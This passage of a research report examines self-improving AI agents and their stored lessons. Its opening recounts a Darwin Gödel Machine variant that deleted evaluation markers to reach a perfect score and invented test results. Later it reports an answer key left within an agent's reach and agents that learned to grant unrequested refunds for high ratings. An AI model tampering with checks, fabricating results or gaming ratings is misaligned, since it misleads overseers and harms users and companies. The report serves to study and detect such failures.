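Sakana AI credits the system's record of changes with exposing variant 114. The archive links every variant to its parent, so a person can read each edit that led to a suspicious score. Only two edits led to this one, and the second deleted the markers. A person could also use the links to find any descendants that had inherited the change. To confirm that the markers mattered, a researcher could restore them and rerun the three tasks.

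Outsiders can do some of this too, because the public code repository, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, links to the model outputs from the paper's experiments. But someone has to choose which variants to examine, and a score of 1.5 after thirty edits might attract less attention than the perfect score after two edits did.

Automated auditors can read every change, but they miss some tampering. The best one that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT 5.6 Sol, found 86.7% of planted tampering when it had to search a whole change, and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the matched harmless edits. An auditor that reads one change at a time can also miss a fault that builds up over several generations. For example, one variant might make the markers optional for speed, and its grandchild might turn them off along with a dozen other settings. Neither edit looks bad alone, so the auditor would have to read them together.

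Reading code changes also can't reveal gaming that happens only when the agent runs. The invented test results came from the language model, whose weights never changed, and the starting agent produced them before the search had edited any code. Catching invented results requires a record of what the agent did, kept where the agent can't edit it.

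## Hyperagents: testing the notes an agent wrote about its own progress

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its lessons mostly as code, so a person had to work out the assumptions behind each change. Its successor also wrote lessons in plain English, with scores attached, so we can check individual notes against the program's own figures. Those figures support some notes much better than others.

### One program with two jobs

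Zhang and colleagues call the successor a hyperagent because it combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the scored work, such as judging a research paper, and the meta agent rewrites the program. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a second model followed a fixed prompt to diagnose failures and propose improvements. A hyperagent can change how it looks for improvements as well as how it does its tasks.

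The first task agent only sends the task to a language model in a single call and returns the reply. The first meta agent is told only to modify any part of the code at a given location. From there the program can add prompts, tools, memory and error handling, but it cannot change the grader, the language models, the task data or the number of rounds. In a side experiment, the researchers let it rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Its rules did somewhat better than random choice and somewhat worse than the handwritten rule, but neither difference was statistically significant.

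The main runs lasted 100 rounds and covered two kinds of work at once. In paper review, the task agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robotics, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting and GPT-4o reviewed the papers, though much stronger models have since replaced both.

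### The tracker and the memory file

The program wrote itself a performance tracker without being instructed to keep records. The tracker saves each version's score and compares the average of the latest five scores with the average of the five before. It treats any positive difference as improvement. That is a weak signal, because the difference would be positive about half the time even if nothing had changed. The latest five versions may also come from different branches of the archive.

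The program also wrote a memory tool that saves labelled, timestamped text to a file. It consulted this file in later rounds before editing the code. Three of the entries, all from the early hours of 7 January 2026, concern paper review. In the first, the program wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate version but "too harsh", while generation 64 was better balanced, and it planned to combine the critical reasoning of 55 with the balance of 64. Twenty minutes later, it recorded that generation 66 had become worse and hypothesized that this was because the changes in generation 65 had "over-corrected". Less than three minutes after that, it recorded a new prompt meant to fix the problem.

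The notes give these figures for the three versions:

| Generation | Accuracy | Share of all papers it accepted | Correct on papers the conference accepted | Correct on papers the conference rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% |

These figures exactly fit a set of 100 papers, half of which had been accepted. Generation 55, for example, would have been right about 19 of the 50 accepted papers and 44 of the 50 rejected ones, or 63 in all. It would have predicted acceptance for 25 papers, those 19 plus the 6 rejected papers it got wrong. The other two rows fit in the same way. The meta agent received feedback from 100 training papers, so these are almost certainly development scores.

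In another summary, the program mistakenly recorded a *reject* rate of 53% for generation 64, although the other figures in that summary imply 47%. It apparently labeled the accept rate as the reject rate. Its next target was a reject rate of 55% to 65%, which is at least 8 points above 47%, rather than the 2 points suggested by the recorded figure.

### Which notes the scores support

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the program had reviewed a different random set of papers. For the difference between two accuracies p and q, each measured on its own 100 papers, it is

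√(p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100)

For accuracies of 63% and 61%, the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points, so the gap between generations 55 and 64 is 0.3 standard errors. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about three times in four. The fall from 61% to 52% is 1.3 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. But the accept rates of 53% and 94% are more than 7 standard errors apart.

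The program therefore had excellent evidence that generation 66 accepted too many papers, and good evidence that generation 55 accepted too few, since 25% is far below the 50% that conferences had accepted. But it had almost no evidence that generation 55 was more accurate than generation 64. Separating accuracies of 63% and 61% by two standard errors would take about 4,700 papers for each version. Generation 55 was also the top scorer among dozens of versions, and picking the top scorer favours versions that scored well by luck.

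These sums assume that each version reviewed different papers, but the versions probably all reviewed the same 100. In that case, an easy paper helps every version, and only the papers that one version got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. If x papers favour one version and y favour the other, the gap in standard errors is roughly

(x − y) / √(x + y)

Testing both versions on the same papers can make a small difference convincing. If generation 64 had been right about nine papers that generation 66 got wrong, and the two had matched on all the others, the gap would be 9/√9, or 3 standard errors. In fact, generation 66 was right about 16 more of the accepted papers and 25 fewer of the rejected ones, so the versions differed on at least 41 papers. That limits the gap to 9/√41, or 1.4 standard errors. Likewise, the gap between generations 55 and 64 is at most 0.4 standard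 errors, while the jump in the accept rate is still at least 5.6, so using the same papers changes none of the conclusions.

The program's target for its next version was 62% to 64% accuracy. On 100 random papers, a version with a true accuracy of 63% would score in that range about 24% of the time. A version with a true accuracy of 61%, no better than generation 64's score, would do so about 22% of the time. Hitting the target would therefore be hardly any evidence that the plan had worked (a likelihood ratio of only 1.1).

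Whether a version is "too harsh" also depends on the share of papers that were accepted. Suppose conferences had accepted only a quarter of the papers, which is closer to the usual rate at large machine learning conferences. If each version's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers stayed the same, generation 55 would be right 75.5% of the time, and generation 64, which the program marked "BEST BALANCE", would be right only 59.5% of the time.

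### Why did generation 66 accept almost everything?

A longer file of the program's notes lists three causes of the leniency: phrases in the prompt such as "critical yet fair" and "recognize strong work", the lack of a clear threshold for borderline papers, and the loss of the rigour that had helped generation 55.

Arithmetic alone shows that the reviewer's leniency is enough to explain the fall in accuracy. A reviewer that accepts 94 of 100 papers when the conference accepted only 50 must make at least 44 mistakes, so its accuracy can't exceed 56%. The cause of the leniency is still unknown.

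Any of the three suspected causes, or a change that the program did not list, could have produced the rise, alone or in combination. For example, a hyperagent can edit the code that turns the model's reply into a verdict. If that code began to read unclear replies as "accept", the accept rate would rise even though the model's judgement stayed the same. An answer template that used "accept" as its sample reply might have a similar effect. The generation numbers also show only the order in which the versions appeared, not their ancestry, so 66 may differ from 64 in many ways besides the changes made in 65.

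The program's repair could not show what the cause was either. It added explicit rejection criteria, set thresholds of about 40% for acceptance and 60% for rejection, and told the reviewer to reject borderline papers. Almost any instruction to reject more papers would lower a 94% accept rate, whatever had raised it. Yet the program stored a general lesson that the words "fair" and "recognize" had made the reviewer too lenient.

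To test that lesson, a researcher could start from generation 66 and replace only the blamed phrases with neutral wording of about the same length. If those phrases caused the high accept rate, it should fall well below 94%, and adding them to generation 64 should raise its rate well above 53%. To separate the effects of all three suspected changes, the researcher could make eight versions from the same parent, one for each combination. Repeating the test with other neutral wordings and new papers would show whether the result depended on a particular wording or sample.

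This would take little compute. Reviewing 100 papers uses about half a million tokens, the small units of text that language models process, so the eight versions would use about 4 million, compared with about 84 million for a full run of the system.

In their controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced whole components, such as the archive or the meta agent's ability to edit itself, but never an individual note. Based on their reading of the code and logs, they credit the tracker and the memory with helping later improvement, but they did not test whether later versions acted on the stored lessons.

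The program did diagnose one fault. It wrote a check to detect reviewers that gave nearly every paper the same verdict, and this caught a version that accepted 99% of papers and was right on 49% of them. After a correction, the verdicts were more balanced and accuracy rose to 63%. On 100 papers, that rise is about 2 standard errors, and 63% is 2.6 standard errors above what guessing would achieve on an even mix. As with Eurisko's loosened rule, a second measurement exposed the fault. The accept rate can distinguish a reviewer that accepts everything from one that guesses at random, which accuracy alone can't do.

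### Results on held-out tasks

In paper review, the median test score across five runs rose from 0.0 for the first agent to 0.710 for the best agents, with a 95% interval of 0.590 to 0.750. But the first agent scored zero because it never returned its verdict in the required format, so the grader marked every answer wrong. An agent that learned only the format could have scored about 0.5 if half the test papers were accepted.

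The reviewer from AI Scientist-v2, an earlier automated research system, is a fairer comparison. It uses a handwritten prompt and scored 63%. For a single agent tested on 100 papers, the difference between 71% and 63% is about 1.2 standard errors. The results are therefore good evidence that the program learned to predict decisions better than chance, but weak evidence that it predicts them better than the AI Scientist-v2 reviewer.

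The task was to predict past decisions, and Zhang and colleagues state that they did not test the quality of the reviews. They suggest that future work should control for the overall acceptance rate and for outcomes the model had memorised, either of which could raise the score even if the model judged papers no better.

A later run, on grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, produced a clear example of a rule based on overall rates. Its best grader reached 60.1% accuracy on the full benchmark, compared with 56.1% for a handwritten grader. The best grader's prompt included the proportions of grades to expect: about 35% full marks, 35% zero, 24% partial credit and 6% almost correct. These proportions may help on a benchmark with that mix, but they would mislead the grader if most of the solutions came from strong students.

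The agents had no access to the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that this prevents direct leaks of the test but doesn't stop agents from gaming the training scores. They warn that a self-improving agent may exploit blind spots in its evaluation, and recommend varied, regularly renewed tests, additional metrics and human oversight. Roesner and Kohno (2026) report in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that the set-up for the system's coding benchmark accidentally left the answer key within the agent's reach, which its developers confirmed.

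Robotics provides better evidence that some of the learning carried over to a new task. During development, the program wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the test, it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. A function that only rewards height teaches the robot to stand tall, which scores 0.348. The hyperagents' functions almost always made it jump, and their median score was 0.372, compared with 0.060 for the first agent. Functions from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted for this work often only made the robot stand.

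The robotics notes were also easier to check than the paper-review notes. One successful change added a list of the simulator's variables. A wrong name makes the reward function fail immediately, and a correct one works for both walking and jumping. Another stored guideline was to penalise departures from a body height of 0.32 metres. That suits walking, but a robot that followed it could hardly learn to jump.

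### A better improver or an easier start?

A hyperagent changes both its task agent and its meta agent during the same run. If later rounds produce larger gains, the meta agent may have become better at finding improvements, or the task agent it was given may have been easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove that the record of a run is sometimes not enough to tell which explanation is right.

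Their Proposition 3 concerns the expected gain g(s, I) when an improver I works on a task agent s with a fixed budget. A later improver is better at s if

g(s, later improver) > g(s, earlier improver)

Both sides contain the same s. But if each task agent always appears with one particular improver, the run shows how well each pair did, but not how well another improver would have done with the same task agent. A theory that the gain depends only on the task agent would fit every observation equally well. No number of such runs can rule that theory out, wherever they start.

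Chen and colleagues give an example with two task agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one looks better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. This is quite realistic because of formatting failures. A hopeless reviewer and a good reviewer that puts its verdict in the wrong field both score zero, but the good one needs only a small repair.

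The proof requires that the same task agent always have the same improver. Hyperagents may not meet this condition exactly, since two histories could lead to the same task agent with different meta agents. But an ordinary run would rarely produce enough such pairs for a useful comparison.

A swap test provides the missing comparison. Chen and colleagues describe one in which the developers of the MetaRSI system made two copies of the same system, then improved the first with the original improver and the second with an updated improver. The updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original.

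The transfer experiment on hyperagents comes close to this design. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of five runs on paper review and robotics and tested it on mathematics grading. They kept its meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. They then chose the grader that did best on validation tasks and measured its gain on test tasks. The median gain was 0.630, compared with zero for the original hyperagent.

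This comparison alone is not a swap test, because it transfers the task agent along with the meta agent. The old and new task agents both scored about zero on mathematics, but equal scores do not make them equally easy to improve. Chen and colleagues, who assessed the version of the study available in October 2026, rejected it as a swap test because both parts had moved. The revision of November 2026 also reports what happened when the researchers transferred each part separately, with five runs for each arrangement:

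| What the researchers transferred | Smallest gain | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| The task agent | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| The meta agent | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Comparing the runs that received only the transferred meta agent with those that received neither part is nearly a swap test. Both groups start from the original task agent, run for the same number of rounds and use the same test tasks. Every run with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.55, while no run with the original gained more than 0.13. If the choice of meta agent made no difference, a split this clean in favour of the transferred ones would happen by chance only once in 252 times. The transferred meta agents were clearly better at producing improvements on this task. The starting task agent could matter too, since one run with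 a transferred task agent and the original meta agent gained 0.56.

The meta agents had the same number of rounds, but a later one may have used more computation because it could make more model calls in each round, up to a time limit. The original meta agent was also a very weak baseline. Most of its graders still scored about zero after 50 rounds, presumably because it had not fixed the answer format. Judging by the proportions in the best grader's prompt, a program that gave every solution full marks in the right format would score about 0.35. A meta agent could therefore achieve more than half of the 0.620 gain merely by learning to read error reports and repair the format.

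The new task was also fairly close to one of the old ones. In both paper review and mathematics grading, a model reads a document and chooses one of a few labels. A harder test would use a less similar task and compare meta agents from the middle and the end of a run, to see whether the later rounds still made them better at making improvements.

The advantage also shrank when the researchers let the meta agents keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred meta agents gave the search a head start, but the experiment does not show that they helped it reach a higher score.

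The experiment also doesn't establish how much the notes contributed to that head start. The transferred hyperagents had features such as performance tracking and persistent memory, and the experiment moved each meta agent as a whole. A meta agent with accurate code for reading test results might do just as well even if its memory file were full of mistaken explanations.

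## Replacing an agent's lessons with nonsense to see whether it uses them

An agent's score can rise after it gains a memory file even if it doesn't use the file's contents. One way to check is to change the contents and run the agent again. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with four memory systems in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They call an agent faithful to its experience if its behaviour causally depends on that experience.

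### Four memory systems and seven changes

All four systems leave the language model's weights fixed. ExpeL collects experience on training tasks, then gives the agent lessons and records of similar successful attempts. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory as it works and supplies heuristics and fragments of solutions, along with the three most similar past problems and their answers. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. G-Memory serves a team of agents and supplies lessons and two sets of records, one prepared in advance and one from the team's own work.

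The 13 models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, though not every model ran with every system. The nine environments covered factual and technical questions (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro), mathematics (AIME 2024 and Game of 24), simulated household chores (ALFWorld) and websites (WebArena and WebShop).

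Zhao and colleagues made three changes to raw experience and four to condensed experience:

| Experience | Change | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Empty | The line introducing the records, with nothing after it |
| Raw | Shuffle | The same records with their steps in random order |
| Raw | Irrelevant | Records from unrelated tasks |
| Condensed | Empty | The line introducing the lessons, with nothing after it |
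| Condensed | Corrupt | The same lessons with key parts altered |
| Condensed | Irrelevant | General statements unrelated to the task |
| Condensed | Filler | Rows of symbols such as dollar signs and asterisks |

In separate runs they removed the records or the lessons altogether, including the introductory line.

One lesson for answering questions was to look up a person's exact name when search results were ambiguous. The irrelevant version replaced it with a remark about literature or art. The corrupted version was a much weaker test, at least in the example the paper prints, because error tags replaced only a few words and an agent could still have read and followed the advice.

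### Records mattered more than lessons

With the largest Qwen3 model, G-Memory completed 105 of the 134 household chores (78.4%). It completed 64 (47.8%) when irrelevant records replaced the ones prepared in advance, and 104 (77.6%) when symbols replaced its lessons. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records cut the score from 75.4% to 47.0%.

ExpeL gave similar results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 53% on 100 HotpotQA questions, and between 47% and 56% after the changes to its lessons. With only 100 questions, these differences are too small to show that the lessons mattered, though a modest effect is still possible.

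In these systems, useful records might have overshadowed the lessons. ReasoningBank has no raw records, so Zhao and colleagues used it to test lessons alone. They ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 584 WebArena tasks in four groups: shopping, managing an online shop, using a forum and reading maps. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate in all four groups. Corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant statements or symbols, barely lowered the rate and sometimes raised it slightly. The content of the lessons made similarly little difference with two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro.

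The agent evidently did better with some text in that part of the prompt, but the wording hardly mattered. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it was responding to surface features, such as the presence of a block of text. A line introducing past experience may make a model work more carefully, but they did not test this.

### Three explanations

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, which are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined tasks that the ReasoningBank agent solved without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, distraction from the goal accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website. In the others, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the page or jumped to a conclusion.

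Condensing experience can also lose information. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) compared eleven memory systems with a plain search of the original conversations. On one benchmark, using GPT-5.6 Luna, the memory systems scored between 63% and 84%, while two rounds of searching the originals scored 90%. Some systems had dropped details, and others had kept them in a form that was harder to find. Remembering conversations is a different task from learning how to act, so this result supports the explanation only indirectly.

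The next explanation is that models give lessons too little weight. Zhao and colleagues estimated the influence of each part of the prompt using gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output. In Qwen3 models running ExpeL, lessons consistently had little influence, records had a moderate amount, and the current attempt had the most in the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the agent's first move, much of its influence would by then have appeared as part of the current attempt's influence.

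The last explanation is that some tasks need no stored experience because the model already knows enough. Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62% and 48% on two sets of 100 questions that required combining several facts. After the seven changes, it scored 63% to 65% on the first set and 43% to 47% on the second, so neither records nor lessons mattered much. Other knowledge tasks also didn't fit the main pattern. On GPQA-Diamond and the MMLU-Pro questions, changing the records and changing the lessons had comparable effects, and on FEVER, changing the records mattered less than it did for household chores.

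Overall performance improved from the 1.7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but the larger models remained insensitive to the lessons. In ExpeL each model writes its own lessons, so the larger models should have had better ones.

### Lessons that changed behaviour as intended

Written notes can matter a lot when they contain information the model could not have known. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. The agents kept a file of general knowledge and a log of events. The researchers then gave them specific goals, such as building as many five-block towers as possible in an hour.

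The island had 12 blocks, enough for two towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra blocks. One agent that had discovered this built six towers on average. After the researchers erased every mention of the technique from its files, it built two, and its scores on three other goals did not change. Another agent had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher. After the researchers erased that technique, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the island's highest point, up from 60 seconds.

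The erasures are much better evidence than a higher score after 30 hours of experience, because each one removed one technique and impaired the goal that needed it. But they covered the log as well as the knowledge file, so we can't tell whether the condensed lesson would have been enough without the record of how the agent discovered it. The researchers also chose which agents to edit, so we don't know how many of the other notes mattered.

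Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, report a broader improvement from lessons alone. Across eight sets of tasks, an agent's average score rose from 79.5% to 87.0% when it received all the lessons from earlier runs. Agents using ExpeL, ReasoningBank or Agent Workflow Memory, which stores short procedures, reached only 80.3% to 81.7% with the same runs. These agents also received text, so the presence of text alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the amount of text varied, so an agent given the same amount of filler would have been a better comparison.

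An agent can also use a lesson without benefiting from it. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents summaries of earlier fixes and counted how many of the file and function names in them the agents later used. The agents used 46% of the names in relevant summaries and 3% of those in unrelated ones, yet they solved 23.2% of the tasks with relevant summaries, the same as without memory. When the agents were given a short document organised by the stages of a repair, they used 69% of the names. The full system built around this document solved 27.6% of tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.22). Agents used only 27% of the names in raw records, so they do not always neglect lessons in favour of raw experience.

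### What an unchanged score can mean

If replacing a lesson with symbols leaves the score unchanged, the agent may have ignored the lesson, or it may already do the same thing without it. For example, a capable model probably checks a person's exact name without a reminder. A lesson about checking names would be true and would match the agent's behavior, but storing it would add nothing.

The good and bad effects of lessons can also cancel out. If an agent's lessons make it succeed at 8 tasks in 100 that it would otherwise fail, and fail at 7 that it would otherwise complete, replacing them with symbols would lower the score by one point, although the lessons had changed 15 outcomes. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but their main results are success rates, which can hide such changes. In some of the failures they describe, the agent cited a stored lesson as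 its reason for skipping a check, so it had clearly not ignored that lesson.

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by separately counting the tasks the agent solved only with memory and those it solved only without it. They also measured how often outcomes change by chance. When they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved.

Reversing a lesson would help separate the remaining explanations, because it gives the agent bad advice, whereas replacing the lesson with symbols only removes information. If the agent ignores its lessons, the reversal should make no difference. If it reads them but already knew the advice, the reversal may mislead it, although a confident agent might notice the error and disregard it. A more reliable test is a lesson containing an arbitrary fact about the environment, such as the format of an unusual command, because the agent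 can't already know it.

An agent can also depend on a lesson that is false. One of the island agents had recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and erasing the lesson raised the agent's score for building a tall tower.

A higher score after adding memory is therefore weak evidence about any particular lesson. The agent may ignore a true lesson and improve because of something else in the prompt, or follow a false lesson and still succeed on the tasks tested. It may also need only some text in the right place, as seems to have happened with ReasoningBank. Even an agent that depends on a true lesson may simply be following an instruction, and testing whether it understands the lesson would require changing the conditions.

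### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

The weight these comparisons deserve also depends on how much the same agent's score varies from run to run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, three times each on 12 groups of web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini. Scores varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the coding site GitLab, for example, the best and worst ReasoningBank runs were 7.8 points apart, compared with 4.4 for runs without memory.

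A memory system can magnify chance differences between runs because an early success or failure changes what it stores, which affects later tasks. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that identical runs differ widely. Across six groups of WebArena tasks, each run in two orders, ReasoningBank increased the variation in 8 of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three runs also give a poor estimate of variability.

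Because of this variation, a difference of a few points between two kinds of replacement text in the ReasoningBank results above could easily be chance. The variation also makes it hard to establish that memory helps. Over three runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3% (p = 0.23). Over six runs, it raised the average from 54.2% to 55.6% (p = 0.07).

Those runs used the benchmark's default order, in which easier tasks tend to come first. Ye and colleagues then shuffled the tasks in two ways:

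| Benchmark and memory system | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |

On WebArena, shuffling the order of the tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into an average loss of about 4.5. Shuffling did no harm on VisualWebArena, whose tasks also involve images. Some WebArena tasks change the websites, for instance by posting to a forum, which could affect later tasks. Running the agent without memory in the same shuffled orders would therefore help confirm that memory caused the losses.

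### What the memories contained

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's lessons and found that many were sensible but useless for the tasks. Some were advice to use an API (a way for programs to exchange data directly), although the agent could only operate a browser. Others were advice to ask the user for confirmation, which the test did not allow, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until time ran out.

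Ambiguous tasks produced other irrelevant lessons. One task asked for something to relieve teeth grinding, and the grader expected the agent to find a mouth guard in an online shop. The agent gave medical advice instead, failed, and stored a lesson about gathering a patient's details before giving guidance. The lesson had nothing to do with why the agent failed, though it would be reasonable advice for a doctor.

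A success could mislead the agent too. When a map website failed to load a route, the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula and multiplied it by about 1.3 to estimate the driving distance. This was accurate enough for it to answer correctly that a university was less than an hour from an airport. The agent stored the method as a reliable fallback, and the earlier it stored such a lesson, the more often it retrieved it in later tasks. But the method could easily give a wrong answer when a task requires an exact travel time.

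These lessons may explain why ReasoningBank's scores could hold up when meaningless text replaced its lessons, but fall when the task order changed. Symbols give an agent nothing to follow, so using them in place of lessons removes both the help and the harm. For example, an agent can no longer waste time trying to follow advice to use an API. Ye and colleagues changed the information available to the model that wrote the lessons, but did not delete individual lessons to test this explanation.

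They gave it the grader's detailed criteria, reported whether each click or text entry had worked, and told it not to recommend APIs or user confirmation. These changes raised the score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, without lowering it in the default order. Both shuffled scores remained below the agent's 54.8% without memory, so missing information was at most part of the problem. The criteria included the exact words the grader checked for in an answer, so some of the improvement may have come from lessons about satisfying the grader, which might not help a person using the same websites.

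## Agents that learn the wrong lesson from past successes

An agent that uses its stored experience can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. This is a particular risk when the experience is a record of past actions and their ratings, because a high rating may reflect something other than good work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents such records and then a request for which the best-rated past action was unsuitable.

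### Unrequested refunds

Suppose a customer service agent's memory contains several conversations in which it gave a refund and the customer rated it highly. When a new customer asks for help but not for a refund, the agent offers one anyway. The rating is the metric, and the goal is to solve customers' problems at a reasonable cost to the company. An unwanted refund may raise the rating without advancing that goal. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro only reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

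The researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance, and tested seven language models on them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took the action that had worked before, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven models and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Without the memories, no model did this in any case.

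The memories clearly caused the behaviour, but the researchers designed the cases to encourage the shortcut, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. They also compared slanted records only with no records. A comparison with records of the same length in which high ratings went to good service would have shown how much of the effect came from the slant.

A longer simulation shows how such a habit might start. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served customers for 100 rounds and added each interaction to its memory. After every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers concluded from the logs that the agent had learned from this one success to associate refunds with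 high ratings. They could have tested this explanation by deleting that record and continuing the simulation.

Telling the agents that memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide independently reduced the average unsafe rate on the handwritten cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem again with newer models and found that memory-driven gaming persisted and that reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection.

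### How a useless action comes to look useful

In the refund example, the refund may really have pleased the customer. An action can also accompany high ratings without affecting them at all. Suppose a shop has 100 regular customers and 100 new ones. Regulars get refunds more often, and they also give higher ratings whether or not they get one:

| Customers | High ratings with a refund | High ratings without a refund |
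|---|---|---|
| 100 regular | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 100 new | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All 200 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Refunds make no difference within either group, yet they seem to raise the share of high ratings from 50% to 80% overall. A causal diagram would have arrows from being a regular to getting a refund and to giving a high rating, but no arrow between refund and rating. If the agent's records don't identify the regulars, the common cause is hidden, and the agent can't find the mistake by studying the records more carefully.

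Keeping only successes can create a false pattern even without a common cause. Suppose an agent solves half of its customers' problems and apologises in half of its conversations, and the two are unrelated. Out of 100 conversations, 25 have both, 25 only a solution, 25 only an apology, and 25 neither. Customers give a high rating if they get either one, and the agent stores only the 75 highly rated conversations. The agent solved the problem in 25 of the 50 stored conversations with an apology and in all 25 without one, because only a solution could have earned those 25 a high rating. In the stored conversations, apologising therefore appears to halve the chance of solving a problem.

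Such errors do more harm in memory than in a single answer because the agent retrieves them again later and they shape its next records, as with the microwave rule in *The Trap of Trajectory*. If the agent in the shop example starts giving everyone a refund, about 130 of its next 200 customers will rate it highly, the same 65% as before. All 130 of those records will contain a refund, and the agent will have no new conversations without a refund to compare them with. The shop will also pay for twice as many refunds.

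### Measuring and correcting false associations

*The Trap of Trajectory* looks for false associations in agents' records by building a causal diagram of each record from the order of events, the agent's actions and their results, and the type of task. It then finds pairs of variables that occur together but have no path of arrows from one to the other. If the diagram contains no explanation for a pair, the method attributes the association to a hidden common cause. The researchers check these pairs with statistical tests, but a real effect missing from the diagram could look much like a false association.

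They used these pairs to build tests from household chores, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. On the household chores, a memory system called A-Mem raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%, but it also raised the rate at which the model relied on associations with a hidden cause from 7.3% to 61.8%. Some increase was to be expected, since an agent without memory has no stored records to mislead it. But they also found that one misleading retrieval could reduce accuracy for several later steps.

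The paper's correction method, CAMEL, changes how an agent searches its memory. Many memory systems represent each entry as a vector (a list of numbers) and retrieve the entries whose vectors are most like the vector for the current query. Entries written in the same situation, such as while standing at a fridge, have a shared component that can make them look relevant for the wrong reason. CAMEL subtracts an estimate of it:

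corrected vector = entry's vector − average vector of entries from the same situation

When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL also identifies directions in which vectors differ more between situations than within them. It moves the entries that depend least on those directions to the top of the results. To reduce bias toward successful attempts, it stores entries based on how much they differ from existing ones, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded.

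With Llama 4 on household chores, CAMEL improved accuracy and reduced all three kinds of error for two memory systems that link entries in a graph:

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Errors from a recorded common cause | Errors from a hidden common cause | Errors from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory | 83.4% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory with CAMEL | 91.0% | 22.9% | 38.3% | 15.8% |
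| AriGraph | 71.6% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 38.7% |
| AriGraph with CAMEL | 83.2% | 27.2% | 42.5% | 20.3% |

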